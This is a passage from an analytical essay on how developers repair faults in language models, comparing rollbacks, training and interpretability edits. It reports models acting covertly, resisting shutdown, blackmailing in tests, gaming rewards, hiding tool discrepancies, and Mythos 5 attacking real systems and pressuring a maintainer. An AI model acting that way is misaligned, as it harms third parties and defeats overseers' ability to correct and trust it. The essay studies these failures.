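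A rollback works on every kind of input, because the old model never learned the new fault. But it discards the update's improvements, and it can't fix a fault the old version already had. OpenAI says the new system prompt removed much of the harm before the rollback, but gives no rates of flattery for either version, so outsiders can't check this.

### Training against covert actions

Users noticed the flattery because it was in the answers they read. Concealment is harder to fix, because training may only teach the model to conceal things better. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to train concealment away, made with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI and Apollo measured covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

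OpenAI trained versions of its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse and raise the problem openly if it can't comply. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments built by different people, independently of the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

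This is the strongest result here for behavioral training, because the tests were unlike the training and the rates fell about thirtyfold. But rare, serious failures remained. The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable.

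Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may explain part of the difference. The models showed more of it after training. The researchers also edited the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they added such remarks.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a model never acts covertly in a test it recognizes. If it fails to recognize a share u of the tests and acts covertly in a share p of those, its overall rate of covert action is u × p. If p stayed the same, u would have to fall by a factor of about 32 to lower o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%. Even if o3 had recognized none of the tests before training, it would have to recognize about 97% of them afterwards. If training also lowered p by a factor of 2.2, as it did for deception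 in the ordinary conversations, u would have to fall by a factor of about 15. Awareness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop unless the tests were very easy to spot, but it could account for a large part of it.

OpenAI concludes that developers probably need tools that reveal a model's motives as well as its inputs and outputs. The study relied on reading the chain of thought, which works only if the model writes its reasoning honestly.

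### Training on the reasons for rules

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to stop an engineer from shutting them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced this behavior in its Claude models.

Kutasov and colleagues investigated the blackmail and made it less frequent without analyzing the network. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. They think that in these unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Training an experimental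 model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The researchers then compared several kinds of training data for Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior in three test scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
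| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get answers with ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt when generating the examples, then removed the instructions before training. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so the data contain no examples of how to act in a test scenario. As the last step in preparing these data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out Claude's intended values. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without this step.

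The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehavior on the tests but not on separate audits. This is risky because the developer loses a warning sign while most of the fault remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

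The improvement from training on the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to prevent reward hacking, and they cannot fully explain why the methods work. Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the blackmail tests and related scenarios, but these cover only the situations someone thought to include. A later post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes other failures in simulated workplaces, where models altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript.

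### Reading activations as text

Interpretability researchers have tried to make the inside of a model as easy to read as its answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models for this purpose. Both models in a pair start as copies of the model under study. The first, A, turns an activation h into a short text z, and the second, R, tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone:

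z = A(h)

ĥ = R(z)

Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared error between an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. This objective does not reward true or even readable text. The researchers therefore first trained both copies of the model on summaries of the passages that had produced the activations, and they penalized the first copy for drifting too far from ordinary language. The finished natural language autoencoders (NLAs) recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

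The explanations often contain false details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the prompt. Claims about general themes and claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations to form hypotheses, then check them with other methods.

Researchers used NLAs in the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian even for text before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. Searching the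 data for mismatched languages would also have found them, but someone would have had to think of running that search.

The audit also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. When researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492, the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubt that it had planned to deceive. A developer would probably fix this fault by training the model to point out conflicting results rather than training it not to plan deception.

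Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. An AI auditor tried to find the motive without seeing the data that had taught it to the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

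Researchers can also use NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the explanations showed signs of awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations.

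These percentages depend on the method of counting. The researchers read 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 explanations suggested awareness. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of responses, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The low figure for real conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that. The method can also miss awareness, as it did on the blackmail test, where it found less than the model stated openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

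Developers can use steering to reduce a model's awareness of being tested and then observe how it behaves. Anthropic's researchers built steering vectors from two matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested. They then steered Opus 4.6 away from test awareness on nine alignment tests. On three of them, signs of awareness decreased steadily as the steering got stronger, both in the NLA's explanations and in the model's output. The other six had shown almost no signs of awareness before steering.

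If a model misbehaves more under this steering, its original score may have been too good. This is the strongest argument so far for working on the internals of a frontier model, because a test based only on outputs can't remove the suspicion so directly. But the steering only improves the test, and the released model, which runs without the vector, still has whatever fault the test revealed. Keeping the vector would not help, because it removes a suspicion that had been making the model behave better. The developer still has to fix the fault, and can then use the same steering to check the result.

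Steering can also cause misbehavior directly. Alignment tests often involve moral dilemmas, so the direction for "this is a test" may overlap with a direction for caution. The model might then misbehave because it has become less cautious, not because it has stopped suspecting a test. A comparison with a random vector doesn't rule out this overlap.

A developer can check this by reducing the suspicion without steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some of the differences could be due to chance. If a model misbehaved more both under steering and with more realistic prompts, the overlap with caution would be a less likely explanation.

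### The 2026 security incidents

Anthropic has also repaired models by rolling them back, once before a release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic changed the environments that had taught these habits and resumed training from an earlier version of the model. In April it froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

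That summer, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, showed a fault that Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed. During a cybersecurity exercise, it published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. According to the prompt, the exercise had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the exercise had left a connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests.

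According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

In July Anthropic said that its models seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the transcript and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the attack to recklessness and to biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever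 way allows the task to continue. The company also examined the model's activations, but found only weak signs that its statements differed from its internal state. In this case, the researchers learned more from editing the evidence and watching the model's behavior than from interpretability.

They found no single cause in the training, but adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Rates measured in a simulation may therefore understate or overstate the danger in real systems.

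The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

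AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often justified an attack with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They conclude that evaluators should treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Otherwise, a model could excuse nearly anything it did in a test.

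Newer models behaved better in this scenario too, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change. A year earlier, OpenAI had faced the same question about its training against covert actions. It is therefore hard to verify a fix for this kind of fault, even when two organizations investigate the same model.

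### What company reports can establish

The companies' best evidence comes from experiments in which they changed one thing. Anthropic further trained an existing model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat or had done so. The resulting model tried to escape simulated test systems and attack others, and it tampered with its own reward. The same model without this training misbehaved less. This supports fixing the environments, although Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents. The comparisons among kinds of training data for Sonnet 4 are also useful because they changed one thing.

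Comparisons between released models are weaker evidence. Mythos 5.1 differs from Mythos 5 in many ways, and no one has published results for a copy with all the other changes but without the alignment training. Published reports also cover only the faults that companies noticed and chose to describe, and a report on a successful repair does not show how many other attempts failed.

The researchers who studied the rigged calculator withheld their system prompt, which makes the experiment harder to repeat. But Anthropic published the full transcript of Mythos 5's PyPI attack, so outsiders can test the company's interpretation. Anthropic also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate its four incidents.

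In these accounts, developers repaired models by rolling them back, writing new system prompts, and changing training data, rewards and environments, with monitors as a further safeguard. They used steering only to study or test models. The accounts provide some evidence of how well training repairs a commercial model, but they include no example of a released model repaired by an edit.

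## What interpretability teams have chosen to work on, and why

Immaturity may be the only reason the companies don't use editing to repair their models. Interpretability researchers are well placed to judge whether editing will mature. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a team of them, with access to frontier models and unpublished experiments. Both teams once hoped to understand networks completely but have since turned to narrower problems.

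These choices are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a team can drop a promising method when other work would produce results sooner. Suppose a team would drop a method 80% of the time if it were a dead end, and 40% of the time if it would eventually work. Seeing the team drop it then doubles the odds that it is a dead end, so someone who thought the two equally likely would now put the probability of a dead end at two in three. Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025 after publishing poor results with them, so anyone who has already taken those results into account learns little more from the decision.

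### DeepMind's turn to practical problems

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained the DeepMind team's wider change of direction. The team had wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out everything the weights compute. It now chooses problems whose solutions would help things go well when AI reaches abilities as broad as a person's, which is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its members want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five years. Researchers who expect AGI much later have less reason to make the same change.

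Part of the explanation is that models have become more interesting to study, because they now show faults that researchers could once discuss only in theory, such as behaving differently when they recognize a test. Researchers have also become better at making model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault.

The team was also disappointed with its own and others' attempts at reverse-engineering. Some of the obstacles are familiar from theory, such as overlapping features and networks that compensate when researchers disable a component. Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also capture concepts that smaller ones miss, so what the smaller ones leave unexplained is not just noise. Newer models are even harder to reverse-engineer because they reason at length, choose words partly at random and use outside tools.

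Nanda and colleagues think that a network has some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behavior, and a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the legible structure. Hendrycks and Hiscott hold a similar view, but Nanda and colleagues are more hopeful about what researchers can do with partial understanding.

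The team uses proxy tasks to test whether a partial understanding is useful. Researchers choose a "North Star", a goal that matters for future systems, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested. They then choose a measurable task on today's models to stand in for it. A proxy task is good if success would convince them that they are closer to the goal. Researchers can still fit their methods too closely to the proxy. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

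The team thinks it would have made much faster progress on SAEs in 2024 if it had worked this way. It had measured how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features, but nobody knew what accuracy would make them useful. The researchers learned more from testing specific predictions, most of which proved false, such as that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar inputs. They still value SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal. When researchers already know what they want to study, as developers fixing a known fault usually do, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead.

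One project of this kind, which the team supervised, produced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). The project aimed to control what a model learns when developers can't remove a misleading cue from the data. In the proxy task, every training example contained the cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They first tried removing unwanted directions from the gradients, but this failed, much as deleting the pirate direction from each update had failed for Goodfire. They eventually removed the directions from the activations instead.

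### Trying the simplest method first

Nanda and colleagues also tell researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and to add complexity only when these fail. Their example is an experiment in which a model solves math problems after being told that the system will shut it down before it has finished them all. The model can prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

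The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought and concluded that the model was confused about whether to prioritize the math or the shutdown. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. The added instruction both tested their diagnosis and fixed the behavior. This fix may not work on every model, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same clarification.

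Nanda and colleagues take a similar view of training. They say that fine-tuning or better data is often enough, and they look for problems where it isn't. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because models can recognize text written by other models and most easy ways of making a test look real therefore don't work. Anthropic's researchers used a vector made from a single pair of prompts to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from this awareness, and its measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%.

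A reader of the post asked whether Anthropic had considered steering the released model the other way, so that it would always believe it was being tested. If this had no side effects, it should keep the kinds of misbehavior covered by the tests at 0%. But it would leave in place whatever makes the model misbehave when it thinks a situation is real. It could also encourage attacks on real systems by strengthening the belief that those systems are simulated, which Claude Mythos 5 used to justify such attacks.

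Simple methods may also stop working as models improve. Another commenter gave the example of prefilling, where a researcher writes the opening of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works partly because current models don't guard against it, and the commenter expects more capable models to resist. A proxy task on today's models could therefore favor a method that will soon fail.

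### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding a network's mechanisms makes it much easier to tell which explanation is right when several fit its behavior, for example when a model may be scheming. Gao compares current methods to debugging a program with print statements, which each reveal a little and can together give a misleading picture. A programmer who switches to a real debugger, which can pause the program and show its internal state, often discovers several false assumptions at once.

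Gao also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working if its developer understands why it works, and that the developer will at least get some warning before it fails. A developer without that understanding is like someone who fixes software by changing vaguely relevant settings until the fault disappears, and can't tell what might bring it back. Some of the best behavioral fixes are poorly understood in this way. For example, Anthropic's researchers cannot fully explain why teaching Claude the reasons for its rules works so well, so they can't be sure when it will stop working.

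Existing edits don't do much better by this standard. ROME could change facts even by editing layers where causal tracing had not located them, and later fine-tuning undid many factual edits to Llama 2. Gao's claim is about fixes that rest on a deep understanding, and no published repair of a frontier model does. The claim is plausible but still untested on frontier models, where it matters most.

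Gao answers the complaint that reverse-engineering lacks feedback by proposing two kinds of measure. The first tests explanations of features. Researchers use a written explanation to predict each feature's activations, replace the real activations with the predictions, and check whether the model performs as well as before. The second, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation of a circuit by swapping in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if part of a circuit only records whether a quotation mark is single or double, activations from any text with the same kind of mark should work equally well.

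Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Researchers therefore use weaker versions and make progress by passing stricter ones over time. Gao admits that this gives them a poor incentive, because a more rigorous paper may report a result that looks no more impressive than an older one. Researchers also can't tell from a test on which everything scores zero whether the goal is distant or impossible, so the case for progress depends on the weaker tests.

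Gao points out that circuits have been shrinking. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and did not try to explain the feed-forward blocks. OpenAI's weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the progress, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI trained those models to be easier to interpret. Gao hopes further work could produce an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, from 2018, and that studying it would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

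The strongest answer came from a commenter on Gao's post, who thinks full understanding is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because the model contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Even with plenty of time for each question, the person could be certain of an answer only after showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Gao's side could settle for strong but inconclusive arguments, but self-repair makes even these difficult, and the commenter doubts that such a modest goal would still differ from the pragmatic one.

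For the same reason, nobody can prove that an edit or a round of training has removed every way a fault can arise. Another commenter replied that ambitious work could still ultimately achieve more. Pragmatic methods mostly find a signal of bad behavior and optimize against it, which makes the model more likely to hide the signal. A developer who understood the model better might instead correct the cause of the fault.

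### Trained assistants and the problem of two scoreboards

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research lab Transluce, argues in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) that pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach is indirect and may be impossible. Steinhardt would instead train AI assistants to understand other models, on tasks that require knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding the neurons whose ablation turns a behavior off.

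An assistant that excelled at the second task would be an automatic editor, and a developer could test its proposals without understanding how it arrived at them. Steinhardt and colleagues built the Predictive Concept Decoder to let people see some of what the assistant has learned. Its encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts. Its decoder receives only that list and predicts what the model will do or answers a user's questions about the model. People can inspect the list, but a developer who relied on the assistant would still have to trust that it had not missed a second cause of the fault.

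Anthropic's natural language autoencoders resemble this design, since they pass activations through a written explanation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post by the blogger yogesh, mainly criticizes these autoencoders. In yogesh's view, researchers can judge interpretability by whether it teaches them something about a network or by whether it improves a chosen metric. Pragmatic researchers claim to do both, but their methods require the extra work of using a network's internals and must still beat baselines that don't use them. As a result, yogesh argues, research that improves understanding but not the metric gets dropped.

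According to yogesh, the autoencoders could fail both to give a mechanistic account and to be useful for safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the model writing the explanation could describe structure that isn't there. This is a fair objection to treating the explanations as a mechanistic account, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect them to be useless for safety, since they helped Anthropic's AI auditor.

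DeepMind's own post partly supports the wider worry about metrics. Nanda and colleagues write that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic usually explores a question freely and uses measurable tasks only to confirm what it finds. The team began steering Sonnet 4.5 this way, because it was curious about what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out the blackmail that another vector revealed. A team that had optimized only for fewer mentions of tests might have stopped before finding the blackmail. DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example when researchers have to predict what ablating the refusal direction will do.

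### Anthropic's new priorities and Goodfire's bet

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from its long-term plan to explain networks fully. The team now intends much of its research to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express and on finding the root causes of unwanted behavior, and it also does basic research on how models think and generalize.

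Lindsey gives two main reasons for needing interpretability. First, models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to explain why. These reasons are not much evidence that interpretability already works, and it added little to Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5's attack.

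The update fits Amodei's comparison of interpretability to a medical scan, in which interpretability finds the problem and training treats it. The update is only partly independent of DeepMind's decision, because Lindsey commented on drafts of both the DeepMind post and Gao's reply. Both teams also work for companies that want help with their current models, although Nanda and colleagues deny that pressure to be useful to Google influenced them.

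Goodfire is betting that interpretability can also guide training, by shaping what a model learns from each example. Its essay on intentional design argues that developers currently see the effects of training late, control them imprecisely, and correct them infrequently. Goodfire's approach could conflict with Anthropic's interest in monitoring if training on an interpretability technique eventually makes that technique less reliable, as the post *goodfire and training on interpretability* warns.

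Goodfire also has money at stake. It announced intentional design along with a $150 million investment that valued it at $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with two Goodfire leaders. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had talked to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. That month Goodfire also became one of four outside groups assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

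Goodfire sells interpretability, so its choice to pursue it is less informative than DeepMind's decision to give up an approach in which it had invested heavily. OpenAI's interest shows demand for diagnosis, but it doesn't show that interpretability makes repairs more reliable. Goodfire's experiments are better evidence than its strategy, partly because they include failures, such as the narrow faults in the Dolci data that it could not reliably fix.

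Goodfire's Nick Cammarata has also challenged the pessimism about understanding networks. Cammarata argues that researchers turned to SAEs because neurons looked impossible to interpret, and so studied an approximation of the network instead of the network itself. If the neurons were interpretable all along, the poor results of SAEs reflect the limits of SAEs and don't show that networks can't be understood. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But knowing what each neuron does is only a first step towards explaining how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

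### What the choices imply for editing

A repair plan that requires reverse-engineering an entire frontier model looks unrealistic for the next few years. DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to other work, and Steinhardt thinks complete reverse-engineering may be impossible. As of 2026, Gao, its main defender among the researchers covered here, is working towards an interpretable equivalent of a model from 2018.

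The case against partial, targeted edits is much weaker, because they don't require a complete explanation of the model. Researchers could remove refusals by ablating one direction without knowing how the rest of the network worked, and GPT-6 Astra stopped much of a small model's looping in a similar way. DeepMind's advice makes such edits easier to justify, since it lists steering among the simple methods to try first. But under that advice, an edit must also beat a better prompt or fine-tuning on the same fault, and few published edits have done so.

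Practical concerns may also explain why the companies prefer to repair models by training. Nanda and colleagues note that each added layer of complexity gives engineers more settings to choose and more places for bugs, which matters most in a product. A company that already retrains its models regularly can add a correction to the next round. It would have to apply a steering vector to every request, and its engineers would probably have to recompute and retest the vector for each new model. A company could therefore reasonably choose training even if the edit were just as reliable.

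## How to test which route gives more reliable fixes

Most published experiments were not designed to show whether edits are as reliable as training. Researchers tend to develop one kind of repair and test it on a fault that suits it. Nobody has published a fine-tuning baseline for GPT-6 Astra's edit against looping, and Anthropic's experiments on blackmail compared kinds of training data without trying an edit. Researchers who do compare the two routes may set one up badly, as they did for years with fine-tuning on facts. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticize comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want these methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning too.

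A test that resembles the training data can also mislead, because a narrow fix can pass it. When Anthropic trained a model on scenarios like those in its tests, the model did better on those tests but not in separate audits. Researchers can miss side effects if they score only the target behavior and a few general benchmarks.

### One fault repaired in three ways

The closest published comparison is *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026). It studies OmniLearned, a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum should hardly matter, but it reduced the share of W boson jets that the model recognized from 80% to 54%. The researchers traced the fault to the training data. One dataset recorded fainter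 neutral particles than another, so the model had learned to use faint neutral particles to tell which dataset a jet came from.

The researchers repaired the smallest version of the model in three ways: fine-tuning it, removing three directions they had found with SAEs, and having Claude Opus 5.5 agents edit the weights. The table compares the results on jets that none of the methods had used. The third column shows how strongly the model still reacts to jet changes that should matter. For the last column, they trained a new output layer to predict a jet's mass and measured how far one faint photon shifted the prediction, in GeV, a unit of energy.

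| Repair | Fault remaining | Response to real changes | Parameters changed | Shift in predicted mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 | 10.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 6% | 90% | 63,240 | 5.0 |
| SAE edit | 11% | 78% | 1,533 | 1.1 |
| Agents' edit | 5% | 101% | 10,122 | 1.1 |

Both edits generalized to mass prediction better than fine-tuning did, though none of the repairs had targeted that task. Fine-tuning corrected the classifier's answers but left about half of the fault's effect on predicted mass. Most of the agents' edits added a small detector early in the network that hides faint particles from later layers, which should help any task that relies on those layers.

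The SAE edit did less well on other measures. It weakened the response to real changes the most, and similar edits left 35% and 58% of the fault in two larger models, which the other methods repaired more successfully. The error remaining after the agents' repairs varied up to threefold between runs. The methods also started with different information, since the agents could look up the predictions a repaired model should make. The simplest repair, deleting the faint neutral particles from the input, worked best. It left 1% of the fault and changed no weights. Flattery has no such filter and no exact definition of the right answer, so the ranking may not carry over to language models.

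### How many tests a rare failure needs

A fix that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a model that answered a billion prompts a day would fail 100,000 times daily.

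Comparing two good fixes takes more trials. Suppose one fails once in 1,000 trials and the other once in 2,000. A tester needs about 47,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

These figures assume independent trials. If a tester samples ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and the prompt alone determines whether the fix fails, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. The model that brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027 could pass any number of tests that didn't include that year.

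*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure rare failures on a given prompt with fewer samples. The method steers a copy of the model to make harmful answers common, samples from the copy, and corrects for the steering by weighting each harmful answer. If p(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the steered copy does, each harmful answer counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of them. The estimated rate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. However, a tester still has to choose the right prompts, and the steered copy has to produce the kinds of harmful answer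 that the original would give.

### What evidence about mechanisms has to add

Knowing how a fix works could support claims about untested prompts. If flattery always depended on one direction in the activations, and an edit stopped the model from using it, no prompt could bring the flattery back. The hard part is showing that flattery always depends on that direction.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that claims about mechanisms must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine Spanish article "el" in sentences about doctors. If every doctor in the test data is a man, the neuron could represent either doctors or men. Testing a sentence about a female doctor would help show which. Without that test, a developer trying to remove a bias about doctors might instead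 damage the model's ability to mark gender correctly. Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods, including SAEs and probes, currently meets all three standards.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes a case of this ambiguity. MEMIT builds on interpretability research suggesting that a model retrieves facts from its representation of the subject's name. The paper finds that MEMIT's edits create an unintended shortcut tied closely to the subject. The earlier research had identified an important location but had not established what the model would learn from an edit there.

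Orgad and colleagues therefore ask researchers to beat the baselines and show that changing the identified component has the predicted effect without altering unrelated behavior. The finding should also hold across random seeds, models and scales. Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten standards for explaining how a model has changed. These include testing both versions on the same prompts, locating the change in particular components, and keeping a record that links each claim to its data and settings.

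Ciaperoni and colleagues also tried the placebo control they recommend. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice and, as the placebo, another copy on correct advice with the same settings. The original model recommended urgent care in 29% of 93 emergencies. Harmful training lowered this rate (95% confidence interval: 8.6 to 29 percentage points). The interval for the placebo ranged from a 4.3-point fall to an 18.3-point rise, so the drop came from the harmful content rather than from fine-tuning in general.

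They then replaced the activations in one late layer of each fine-tuned model with those of the original. This raised the harmful model's rate by 11.8 points but did not significantly change the placebo's. Replacing an early layer in the harmful model had no significant effect either. These results are good evidence that the late layer carries part of the harmful change, though with only 93 prompts the test could miss moderate effects in the placebo.

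### An audit for unexpected side effects

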